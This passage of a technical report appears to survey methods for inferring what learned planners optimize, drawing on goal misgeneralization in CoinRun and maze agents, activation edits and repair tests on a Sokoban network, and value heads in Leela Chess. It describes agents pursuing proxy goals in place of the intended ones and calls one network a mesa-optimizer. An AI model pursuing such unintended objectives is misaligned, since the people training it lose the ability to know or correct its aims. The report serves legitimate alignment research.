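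In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

Later work has reproduced the CoinRun result and shown that small changes to the training levels can prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Training on a few levels that separate two goals can thus change which one a network learns, while testing on such levels after training only shows which one it has already learned.

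The raw scores in these tests are easy to misread as partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive. Another agent in the same study continued to learn in the new levels, without receiving any reward there, and turned back for coins it had missed.

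These results do not show that the CoinRun agents were planners. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur in a network that does no internal optimization, and that their experiments did not test whether their agents did any. In this report's terms, they narrowed down a behavioural objective. To narrow down an internal objective, a researcher would also have to show that the network plans on the altered levels and that the plan determines its moves.

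### When the planner fails the test

A network may depart from an objective's recommendation because it has a different objective, or because it misinterprets the board. Langosco and colleagues saw signs of misinterpretation in a maze game where the agent used keys to open chests. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. A researcher who saw only such an episode might conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the corner.

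One safeguard is to pair each test board with a control board that is just as unfamiliar but on which the rival objectives agree. If the network also plans badly on the control, its plan on the test board is weak evidence of its objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar check. It measured how well agents did on levels where the true goal and a substitute goal agreed. On levels where the two goals differed, it also scored agents by the substitute, which was never used in training. Where agents failed at the true goal, they scored well by the substitute, so incompetence was not the main explanation.

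Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal version. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal from a list with how probable it would be under a simple fixed rule. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent that went straight to where the goal used to be was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorized one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, and it soon becomes impractical in larger games.

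Even a competent planner makes mistakes, so one failed prediction is not enough to rule out an objective. Suppose a network plans suboptimally on 5% of boards, at random. Over 20 test boards, it has a 64% chance of producing at least one suboptimal plan, so a researcher who ruled out every objective that failed once would probably rule out the right one. It is safer to count how often each objective predicts the plan over many boards, including rotated and reflected copies of each. But this does not help with systematic errors, such as the network's failure to complete long routes on very large boards.

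The test can also mislead if the network has mistaken beliefs, because predicting what it would do on a new board under a given objective assumes that it understands the change. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on how well an observer can predict an agent's actions when the observer has to infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. They assume that the agent knows exactly what its actions do in the training environment and always chooses the action it expects to work best. They call an agent *weakly predictable* in a changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if only one action remains.

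In the earlier medical example, the AI is not even weakly predictable. The observer's evidence is compatible with the AI believing that, for patients on the second drug, treatment B's success rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than treatment A's to 80 points higher. Prediction is generally easier when the change creates a situation that was already common in training, but in this example only 40% of ordinary patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces.

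For Sokoban, this suggests testing with familiar objects in new arrangements before trying new objects or rules. The network has probably learned what happens when a box reaches a target, even if the target is in an unusual place. But it may plan as though a permeable wall were solid the first time it encounters one.

### Whether an objective holds everywhere

All of these tests assume that the network has one objective, which stays the same on every board. Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether that assumption makes sense.

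One proposal uses Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter to define an agent's objective as whatever reward function fits the agent's behavior in every possible environment. By this definition, the objective is a stable property of the agent, and tests in a few environments only approximate it.

One objection is that nobody can cleanly separate an agent from its surroundings and put "the same agent" into any environment. On this view, an agent has an objective only relative to a specified range of environments. Others reply that one has to draw a boundary somewhere before asking what anything is optimizing. They also worry that any such range may leave out the change that matters in the real world.

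The researcher who proposed the definition later decided that it described the behavioural objective, not the internal one. A person may be trying to be happy and still regularly do things that make them unhappy. Perhaps only a constant reward would fit everything such a person did in every situation. Yet the person might pursue happiness quite consistently in some situations and something else in others. A description of the internal objective would then have to include the situations in which it applies.

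For game-playing networks, the boundary between agent and environment is fairly easy to draw because the network and the game are separate programs. It is harder to stop the attributed objective from depending on the range of environments considered, as the Sokoban network's trouble with very large boards suggests. The claim that this network ranks routes by whether they bring boxes to targets could be accurate for 8 by 8 boards even if no objective fitted its behaviour on boards of every size. A researcher who makes such a claim should therefore state which boards it covers and treat its extension to other boards as an untested prediction.

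## Intervening on the plan

A researcher can rewrite the plan inside the network instead of changing the board. If the agent then carries out the new plan, the plan controls its behaviour. So far, these experiments have shown that plans drive behaviour in Sokoban networks, but they have revealed much less about why a network prefers one plan to another.

### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues built levels that offer a short route and a long one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region of the board, and the player can walk there by either route. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the player can push the fourth to its target by either route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and made eight rotated and reflected versions of each, for a total of 200 per type. Without intervention, the agent takes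 the short route.

The edits reuse the one-square probes described earlier, which have a vector of 32 weights for each of their five answers. Adding the vector for "right" to the 32 activations at a square raises the probe's score for "right" there. The researchers did the following:

1. They added the "never" vector at squares along the short route, and repeated this at every step of the level.
2. They added a direction vector at the start of the long route, and repeated this until the player stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.
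3. They let the network choose its moves as usual, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

They edited one layer's memory at a time, using five separately trained probes. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent routes: probe vectors | Agent routes: random vectors | Box routes: probe vectors | Box routes: random vectors |
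|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. For agent routes at layer 3, their mean success rate was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. There were only five vectors, so at least one must have succeeded in more than 60% of levels. Apparently, almost any disturbance along the short route can send the player the other way. The result for box routes at layer 3 is more convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

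When the researchers decoded the plan four steps into an edited level, the arrows followed the long route. This was almost guaranteed at the edited squares, because the probes read the same kind of vector that the researchers had just added. But they had written only the first arrow of the long route, so the network must have computed the rest.

In another experiment, edits made the agent play better. The researchers used 200 corridor levels like those described earlier, in which the agent pushes the near box onto the target at the entrance and blocks its own way. The agent solved none of them without edits. In one version, the researchers wrote a single step into its plan, in which the player walks onto the entrance square. The agent then often moved the near box out of the way and solved the level. Like the gains from waiting, this suggests that the agent usually fails because its search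 is unfinished, not because its objective overvalues the immediate +1.

### What the success scores measure

Taufeeque and colleagues edited path channels without using a probe. They measured how often an edit could change the agent's next move in a sample of 10,000 moves from ordinary levels. Their 2025 paper compares the results with scores for probe-based edits.

| What the researchers edited | Score |
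|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next move (two groups) | 99.7% and 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using a probe | 20.7% |

These scores are not comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, because a single changed move counts as a success here, whereas they required the agent to complete a whole level by a particular route.

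The scoring is also lenient. The probe figures come from the group's 2024 paper, in which Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect each move in all three other directions and counted a success if any attempt worked without obviously trapping a box. Individual attempts worked only 49.3% of the time for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. Three independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once about 87% and 20% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could account for the higher scores. The path-channel scores use the same approach, so a score of 88.1% does not mean that researchers can send the agent in a chosen direction 88.1% of the time.

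Agent path channels score low partly because they affect the move only when the player is not pushing a box, and the score also includes cases where the player is pushing one. The channels that hold only the next move score highest, but editing them is close to choosing the move for the agent. A high score therefore shows control over the agent, but not necessarily over its plan.

### Why a followed plan says little about the objective

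The route edits show that the agent's actions follow its plan. The objective affects an earlier step, when the network ranks the available plans, and the edits bypass that ranking. Suppose that the last box's target is against the right-hand wall, and the box can reach it by a short route or a long one. Five of the six objectives listed earlier would favour the short route if it were open and the long one if it were closed. Writing "never" along the short route in effect closes it. The agent would then take the long route under any of the five, so observing this behaviour does not help distinguish between them.

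The "never" edit may work by changing a belief. The network might treat the edited squares as impassable, which would make the long route the best one left. An observer who didn't know about the edit might think the agent liked long routes.

When Bush and colleagues added only the direction vectors, without the "never" vectors, fewer edits succeeded. The drop was much larger for agent routes than for box routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the player's path mainly by avoiding squares marked "never". The network's usual preference for the short route may also have survived the edit and sometimes outweighed it. If so, a researcher could learn more by interfering less and watching what the network does with the altered plan.

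### Editing once and letting go

In a *repair test*, the researcher writes a plan into the network once, stops editing, and decodes the plan after each tick. If the network replaces the plan, the new plan is evidence of what the network ranks higher.

Intervening on the plan could close a loophole in the earlier test, in which one box is stuck in a corner. A planner whose only objective was to end the episode might still push the free box onto its target by chance. In a repair test, researchers would write in a plan that leaves the free box on an ordinary square. A planner pursuing the training reward should change this plan, while one whose objective doesn't depend on where the box ends up should have no reason to.

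A repair test could also help distinguish a built-in penalty for each step from a side effect of how the search works. The researcher would write a complete long route and a complete short one to the same target into the network, then let it run without further intervention. If the network reliably kept the short one, something other than how soon a route is completed must favour short routes.

The published evidence comes close to such a test but is mixed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of these three Sokoban papers, told Filan in *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming* that researchers can write a completely new plan into the network and the network will execute it. But the 2024 paper reports that when the researchers stop enforcing a suboptimal plan, the network usually forms a better one and follows it, though the paper gives no figure for how often this happened.

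This apparent repair may be the original plan returning, because the researchers had edited only the square occupied by the box, target or player, and the rest of the plan was still in memory. In the 2025 experiment described earlier, there was no old plan to restore, and the network kept the longer of two partly written paths. That experiment used a single level, but it shows that the network does not always repair a poor plan.

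The 2024 paper also reports that edits tend to fail when they would cause an obvious deadlock. For example, the network avoids pushing a box against a wall if the box would later have to leave it to reach its target. A planner whose only objective was to get boxes against the right-hand wall should not resist a push towards that wall, so resistance would be evidence against that objective. But the paper suggests that these failures, too, may come from the contradictory information left on other squares.

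A better repair test would write the new plan into all three layers, remove the old one, and use many boards where the rival objectives would lead to different repairs. None of the papers cited here reports such a test.

### Editing the target

Another approach is to edit the network's representation of the target and check whether the plan changes to match. In the Sokoban network, eight channels mainly mark targets. A researcher could lower their activation at the real target, raise it at an ordinary square, and decode the plan. If the box's route now ended at the ordinary square, that would rule out the right-wall objective and any other objective that ignores targets. It would not show whether the objective is to get boxes onto targets or to finish the level, since both depend on where the targets are.

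An encoding of the board enters every layer at every tick, so routes would keep starting from the real target even if the researcher erased it from the eight channels. The researcher would have to edit that encoding too, which would make the experiment much like showing the network a different board.

None of the papers cited here reports this test for Sokoban. In the 2024 paper, edits based on a "next target" probe had the intended effect on the agent's action in only 4.6% of attempts. The probe was not very accurate, with an F1 of 54.3%, so the low success rate doesn't show that the network's plans are independent of its targets.

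### The maze network and its cheese channels

An earlier experiment did redirect an agent by editing its network's representation of a location. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

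The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid. The researchers inspected them and found that 11 track the location of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the activity of these 11 channels with their activity from another maze, and looked at the network's most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

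They then changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, setting an activation in one of these channels to +5.5. In many mazes, the agent went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but the control was only partial. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average probability per step (a geometric mean) that the network gave to the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.695 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more reliably, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

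Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. Another interpretation is that they represent a *percept*, the place where the network registers cheese, and that the edit moves the apparent cheese without changing what the agent seeks. Most of the evidence favours this second interpretation:

- The edited agent sometimes ignores the chosen location, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores real cheese.
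- The researchers recorded how the activations change when cheese is added to a maze, and subtracted that difference. In most of the mazes they show, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese, although in a few it did not.
- The difference recorded in one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. A change to what the agent seeks should not depend on where the cheese happens to be.

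One could object that the distinction is empty for this network. If the network uses the cheese's location only to head towards it, "where the cheese is" and "where to go" may be the same representation. The distinction would matter in a maze with two kinds of object, such as cheese and gems. Editing a percept would make the network treat one particular gem as cheese, whereas editing a goal would make it head for gems wherever they were, in any maze, while it still represented the cheese correctly.

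A comparable edit in Sokoban would change the input weights rather than the activations, so that routes started from another kind of square instead of from target squares. This would test whether the objective can be separated from the planner. The papers cited here do not report this experiment either.

The maze results also may not involve planning. Garriga-Alonso's group first studied maze networks too, and found one that filled in dead ends until only the path to the goal was left. He told Filan that mazes put less pressure on a network to learn long-term planning, partly because an agent can correct a wrong turn. He expects the Sokoban network to be largely devoted to solving levels, but thinks that trained networks probably also contain other mechanisms, such as a tendency to go right. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied gives some support to this view. They used three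 distances in each maze to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. Describing this network as having a single fixed destination would be wrong in many mazes.

### Finding the point where the choice flips

Since the Sokoban network keeps the route with the stronger activation, a researcher could gradually strengthen the weaker route until the network switches to it. The boost needed to reach this *flip point* would measure how strongly the network had favoured the other route. Amin and Singh's method, described earlier, similarly adjusts the odds of a gamble until the agent is indifferent.

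Suppose the last box can reach its target in seven pushes, and the researcher compares this route with longer ones on different boards. The table shows how much less the longer routes are worth, assuming the player never has to walk between pushes.

| Length of the longer route | Shortfall under the training reward | Shortfall without the step cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pushes | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 11 pushes | 1.36 | 1.05 |
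| 13 pushes | 1.98 | 1.53 |

Short routes may win only because they connect first. To test this, the researcher could write both routes in full at the start. If connecting first is the only advantage, the boost needed should then not depend on length. If the network's ranking reflects either of these rewards, longer routes should still need larger boosts.

It could not separate the training reward from the version without a step cost. The middle column's figures are all about 1.29 times those in the right-hand column. Nobody knows how much activation corresponds to one unit of reward, so both columns predict the same pattern of boosts. To separate them, the researcher would need pairs of plans that trade steps against early box bonuses, like the 21-step and 23-step plans in the previous section. For similar reasons, flip points cannot separate a reward from its double. They cannot reveal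 a shaped twin either, since they too compare complete plans.

The network has built-in biases, such as the one towards "down", so switching it from one route to another can take some boost even when the routes have equal value. The researcher would have to measure these biases before interpreting any flip point. Testing equal routes in several orientations would give a baseline to subtract.

None of the papers cited here reports a flip-point test. The nearest result comes from the level with two partly written paths, where the network's choice flipped when the researchers left out three squares of the longer path instead of two. But they varied how much of the path was missing, not its strength, and both paths led to the same target. Bush and colleagues did vary the strength of their edits, but they reported the share of levels in which each strength worked, not the strength at which the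 network's choice flipped in each level.

### How an edit can mislead

An edit can push activations outside the range in which the network normally works. Bush and colleagues found that edits failed when they were too weak or too strong. Writing more squares of the long route helped when edits were weak but made the results worse when they were strong. The 2024 paper reports that strong edits can make the agent move at random. A network that abandons a plan after such an edit may be malfunctioning, and an observer could easily mistake this for a preference.

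Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this risk in 2024 by changing the activations only enough to raise the probe's score to a chosen level. They say this more precise method was necessary to redirect the agent on difficult standard levels. Another safeguard is to copy activations from a real position, as Mini and colleagues did using a second maze. Such activations are realistic individually, but they may still conflict with the rest of the network's activity.

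Repeating an edit at every step can prevent the repairs that would reveal a preference. Bush and colleagues reapplied the "never" vectors throughout each level, so the network could not restore the short route. This was reasonable for showing that the agent follows its plan, but it would hide the result of a repair test.

An edit can also disable the repair mechanism. In tests on 512 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative activations that normally erase a blocked route to be positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves and 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves. A researcher who wrote strong positive activation over an obstacle might therefore see the network keep an impossible plan and wrongly conclude that the plan was compatible with the network's objective.

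Finally, backup mechanisms can undo an edit or hide its effect. The Sokoban network holds its plan in several places, with three to six box channels for each direction. If a researcher edits one channel or one layer, the others may restore the original plan within a few ticks. An unchanged plan could then mean that the network's objective favors it, or only that the researcher missed a copy. To tell these apart, the researcher could first write in a different plan that scores the same as the original under every candidate objective. If the network still restores the original, the cause is probably a surviving copy or a bias in the search.

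## Reading value estimates separately from the policy

Even when a researcher knows a planner's complete policy and its level of noise, one number per state remains undetermined, which is the planner's value for that state. Reading the planner's values would supply this missing information. Many game-playing networks output a value estimate at every move, but the estimate reveals the planner's objective only if the planner uses it to rank plans. The Sokoban network's value head plays no part in choosing its moves.

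### From values to rewards

Rearranging the earlier rule for Q(s, a) gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

In the three-state chain, the original reward and its shaped twin lead to the same plan, "go, go", but their values differ.

| | Original | Shaped twin |
|---|---|---|
| V(s0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| V(s1) | 1 | −4 |
| Recovered reward for "go" at s0 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 × (−4) = 4.5 |
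| Recovered reward for "go" at s1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −4 − 0 = −4 |

The value at the starting state is 0.9 under both objectives, so reading that value alone would not distinguish them. The value at s1 does distinguish them, which no plan in this game can do.

The calculation requires the right discount factor. A researcher who assumed the planner did not discount would get 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for the first move under the original reward and report a step cost that does not exist.

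It also needs Q, but the Sokoban network's value head outputs only V. Q equals V for any move an optimal planner makes, so the researcher can still solve for that move's reward. If the planner rejects a move, Q can be no higher than V, which gives only an upper limit on the reward. Reading V only along the plan therefore determines the rewards only for moves in the plan. In the earlier Sokoban example, it would not reveal the reward of 15 for pushing the last box into a distant corner.

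A noisy planner reveals more, because its action probabilities show how much worse it rates the moves it usually rejects. For the kind of noisy planner that Cao and colleagues study, the reward is

f(s, a) = λ log π(a given s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

The policy alone does not determine V, but if the researcher can also read V, only one reward remains. Suppose λ, which sets the size of the bonus for varied choices, is 0.1. Under the original reward, the agent chooses "go" in s1 with probability 0.65, and V(s1) is 1.04, slightly above 1 because it includes the bonus. The formula gives rewards of −0.04 + 1.04 = 1 for "go" and −0.10 + 1.04 − 0.94 = 0 for "stay". Under the twin, the probabilities are the same but V(s1) is −3.96, so the formula gives −4 for "go".

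Without a reading of V, researchers have to assume something about it. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods take the probability of an action to depend only on its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that all states have the same value or that the agent never looks ahead, which is a poor fit for a planner.

If the researcher's estimate of V is off by e(s) in each state, the recovered reward is off by e(s) − γe(s′), which is a potential shaping term. The mistaken reward would still predict the planner's behaviour perfectly, so comparing its predictions with the network's actual moves would not expose the error.

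### What a value head learns to predict

The main objection to using a value head is that researchers train it to predict something they already know. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The agent plays, the training program calculates a target value for each position from the agent's rewards, and an update reduces the squared difference between the target and the value head's output. The value head therefore learns to estimate the training reward that the current policy will collect, whatever criterion the policy itself uses.

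Suppose the Sokoban network's objective were to end the episode. Three pushes from the end of a level, an accurate value head would still output 10.06, and after one push it would output 10.47. Solving for the reward gives 10.06 − 0.97 × 10.47 ≈ −0.1, the step cost. The researcher would have recovered the training reward, which the designers had specified before training.

Only the policy head picks the Sokoban network's moves, so deleting the value head after training would not change them. The value head does influence the policy during training, and Garcin and colleagues found that a critic with its own network can bias the policy's updates in ways that make the critic's predictions easier. This influence shapes how the policy develops, but it is not a criterion that the trained policy applies.

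If a policy needs value information internally, a probe might find it there. Garcin and colleagues compared agents that have separate networks for the actor (the part that chooses actions) and the critic with agents in which the two share most of their network. They estimated how much information each part's internal representation contains about various quantities. The table shows how these estimates change relative to a shared network for agents trained on Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels.

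| What the representation reveals | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the present state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

The separate critic retains much more information about the level and how the game unfolds, while the separate actor retains what identifies the action. Yet the actor contains about as much information about value as the critic, even though it was not trained to predict value. A researcher could therefore decode value from a network that only chooses moves.

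This result doesn't fix the approach, for two reasons. First, Garcin and colleagues calculated "value" from the training rewards that followed each state, so a probe fitted to the same quantity would again target the training reward. Second, the actor may not use value information. In their assembly-line example, an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The smallest representation that still allows perfect play has only two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". It contains no information about future reward, so an agent can act optimally without representing value.

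### When the value estimate chooses the move

In other systems, the value output does help choose the move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues note in *Interpreting learned search* (2025) that DeepMind's AlphaZero and its successor MuZero choose moves using value estimates that a search passes back from later positions. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and MuZero also learned its own model of how a game unfolds.

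Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, its policy head assigns probabilities to moves to guide the search, and its value head predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The search visits moves more often if they have a higher probability or a better predicted result, and the engine plays the most visited move.

The forgotten puzzles, in which the network's policy head prefers the wrong move, show how much the value head matters. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on all 8,648 of them, varying the number of positions (nodes) it could examine.

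| Nodes | Puzzles in which the engine plays the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 (the policy head's first choice) | 0.0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The network is the same throughout, but the engine's choice changes because the search uses the value head's ratings of later positions. Incorrect ratings also affect the choice. The kind of search used in Leela's training missed the winning move in 49 puzzles, and in most of these the value head had rated the position after that move as losing.

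For the engine with search, the value head supplies a large part of the criterion for ranking moves, but the policy head also influences which moves get examined, and the default settings add a small adjustment for the number of moves left in the game. For the network without search, the value head is a poor guide to the policy's move choices. It favoured the winning move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, but the policy head did not choose it in any of them.

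The 97.0% figure compares the positions *after* each move, so it does not show that the network recognizes the win and prefers to play safe. The value head does not rate these positions as winning before the winning move. In the puzzle position itself, it gave an average win probability of only 21.6%, against 63.0% in puzzles that the network solves. After the winning move, the average rose to 75.6%.

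Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure by checking whether the value head agrees with the policy. They averaged the value head's win probabilities after every legal move, weighting each by the probability that the policy head gives the move. The average was 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value head therefore estimates the result of the network's own play, including its mistakes. On average, the policy head gave the winning move a probability of only 16.9%, yet that move accounted for 56% of the expected wins.

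This matters when solving for a reward. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, a researcher who mistook 21.6% for the value of best play would calculate a reward of 0.216 − 0.756 = −0.54 for the winning move. That would be a heavy penalty in a game that rewards only the result, and Leela has no such penalty. The correct calculation uses the value of the winning move itself, which equals the value of the position it leads to, and gives a reward of zero.

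### Looking for one score per plan

If the Sokoban planner does not use its value head, it might use another internal estimate instead. Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, proposed that such a network holds several candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it serves the objective, and that probes could detect these evaluations. To develop the probes, he built toy models with known rewards. Finding the planning in them was very easy, so he thought the models were unrealistic.

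He later explained the idea more fully to Filan. A planner imagines several futures, evaluates each one, and carries out the plan with the best evaluation. The network's activations should therefore contain a number for each option and a mechanism that picks the largest. Researchers could search for that mechanism even if they don't understand how the network represents the futures or what goes into the evaluation. Finding thousands of instances of it might show when a network expects a large reward, and setting the numbers to zero might prevent the network from pursuing long-term goals.

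Filan objected that scoring options does not imply a long-term goal. Someone who likes waving their left arm could add 1,000 points to any action that involves waving it and then pick the highest-scoring one. Garriga-Alonso replied that a network would probably store short-term goals more efficiently as ready-made skills, without explicitly comparing options. He also said that he did not entirely believe the hypothesis, and that a network may pursue a goal without explicitly imagining and evaluating futures.

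The evidence from Sokoban has not supported the simple version, since his group's probe for the value of each plan failed. Even a successful probe would have left some ambiguity, because scores for complete plans cannot distinguish an objective from its shaped twin. A researcher would also need scores for positions partway through a plan, such as s1 in the chain.

### Path channels as a value function

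Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban network evaluates routes with the same path channels that store them. Each activation in a path channel corresponds to a square and a direction, much as a Q-value corresponds to a state and an action. The negative activation that travels back from a wall acts like a bad outcome, which lowers the Q-values of the moves that lead to it, and the winner-takes-all mechanism acts like choosing the highest Q-value. Researchers can affect the network's choice by changing these activations, but not by changing the value head's output.

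In the conference slides on this work, Taufeeque and colleagues call the result "sort of a value function". The analogy fails in several places, most of which they acknowledge:

- Q scores an action in a complete state. The network handles each box separately, so no single activation scores an arrangement of the whole board.
- Each of the network's three layers has its own plan and its own version of the values.
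- Q depends only on what happens from now on. The network's kernels carry activation both forwards and backwards, so the start of a route can affect the score at its end. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the effective value of a plan as an equilibrium that the activations reach, not as a number that the network calculates and stores.
- With discounting or a step cost, Q is lower when the reward is further away. The path activations do not reflect the length of a plan.

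A made-up example shows how these differences affect the reward calculation. Suppose the activation is 1 on every square of a three-push route to a target. If we treat these activations as Q-values with a discount factor of 0.97, the first two pushes each receive a reward of 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 and the last receives 1. The calculated reward therefore includes a small bonus for pushing, whereas the training reward includes a penalty. With no discounting, the first two pushes receive 0 and the last receives 1, which better describes a search for targets. But nobody has measured a discount factor in the path channels, so the researcher would be choosing between these rewards without a measurement to support either.

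Editing is also less informative here than it would be if the network stored each route's score separately. The same activations store a route and determine how strongly it competes with others, so a researcher who raises a route's "value" also writes more of the route into memory. If the network then takes that route, the cause could be the higher score or the more complete route.

Taufeeque and colleagues think that the value head probably calculates its estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. A count would be useful because each remaining push adds a step cost and delays the final prize. If they are right, the network derives its value estimate from the plan rather than the reverse. The step cost could then affect the value estimate without affecting how the path channels rank two routes.

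### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Garriga-Alonso's group first called this network a mesa-optimizer because of its behaviour. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post announcing their copy of the DRC, reports that the network often walks in loops before it tries to solve a level. When the researchers gave it time to compute at the start, 75% of the loops in the first five steps disappeared. One reader asked how they knew that the network used this time to search. It might instead be analysing the current board more deeply, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires a search through possible options.

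*Interpreting learned search* answers much of this question, because it traces the search described earlier to particular weights and tests several of its steps by intervention. From this, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network an agentic mesa-optimizer, meaning one that pursues a goal by acting in an environment. They consider it harmless that the network's learned value function leaves out the step cost.

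The case for calling this a search is strong. The quantity that selects routes also differs from the training reward, which is significant because theorists had warned that this could happen. The difference may be larger than the paper suggests, because a value function that ignores route length leaves out discounting as well as the step cost.

Whether the network's *objective* leaves them out depends on whether we treat the competition that short routes usually win as part of the objective or as a tendency of the search, as discussed earlier.

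The mechanism also leaves several questions about the objective open:

- Routes to targets would look the same whether the network's objective were to place boxes or to finish levels.
- Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another. Without that, nobody can say how it weighs placing one box now against placing two later.
- The network can favour or reject a route by adding activation to it or subtracting some. The researchers report that the channels they could not interpret sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult levels. Considerations that nobody has identified could therefore affect the ranking.

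The paper's evidence that the network uses an internal quantity to select routes is therefore much stronger than its evidence for any particular description of the network's objective.

### Comparing weights after retraining

Another way to look for an objective is to change it and see which parts of the network change. One alignment researcher tried this by training a small reinforcement learning model on one reward for a long time, until it had presumably learned its environment well, and then training it on a second, unrelated reward in the same environment. If the model had already learned how the environment worked, the second round of training should mainly have changed its objective. The difference between the weights before and after that round would then show where the model stored its objective.

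To test this idea, the researcher subtracted the difference from the first model's weights. If adding it had taught the model to pursue the second reward, subtracting it might produce a model that avoided that reward. Since the subtraction would also damage the model's general abilities, the researcher briefly retrained the resulting model on the first reward. The retrained model did not visibly avoid the second reward.

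The researcher identified two mistaken assumptions. The first was that the model works out its policy afresh from its knowledge and objective. If training has instead built the policy directly into the weights, training on a new reward changes the policy and the model's picture of its environment, along with any objective. The second was that weights and objectives are linearly related, so that reversing a change in the weights reverses the change in the objective. There is no reason to expect this in neural networks. The model also may not have had a separate objective, since it could have been following a collection of habits that different situations trigger.

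The researcher suggested improving this by retraining many copies of the network on different rewards and combining the weight changes, so that incidental changes cancel out. A simple average might also cancel the changes to the objective, because each copy would be learning a different objective. Looking for weights that change in every copy, in whatever direction, might work better.

The Sokoban network would be a better subject because researchers already know what many of its weights do. They could retrain it to push boxes onto a different kind of square. If the weights that start routes changed but those that extend routes and settle conflicts between them did not, this would be good evidence that the objective is separate from the planner. The conflict-settling weights reached their final pattern after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, so there is a stable mechanism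 to compare. None of the papers cited here reports this experiment.

### Checking a value estimate before using it

A researcher who hopes to recover a planner's reward from its values can work through four steps:

1. **Find an estimate.** Look for an output, channel or probe reading that tracks how good a position or route is, and record how anyone trained or labelled it. A probe trained on the rewards that followed each position will find an estimate of the training reward if it finds anything.
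2. **Test whether changing the estimate changes the choice.** Raise the estimate for the second-best option without altering anything else, and check whether the planner switches. The Sokoban value head fails this test by design. Leela's value head should pass it when the engine searches.
3. **Check it on plans not taken.** Read the estimate for rejected moves and for positions away from the plan. Then check whether the value of each position matches the average over the moves the planner might make there, as Sandmann and colleagues did. If it does, the estimate describes the planner's actual play and not necessarily the best play.
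4. **Solve for the reward.** Use the formula that matches the planner's noise, with a discount factor that the evidence supports, and predict the plan on a board that played no part in the calculation. A wrong prediction shows that the estimate, the discount factor or the assumed planner is wrong. A correct one still leaves the reward uncertain by any shaping that errors in the value estimates have introduced.

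## Deciding which ambiguities matter and how to report the result

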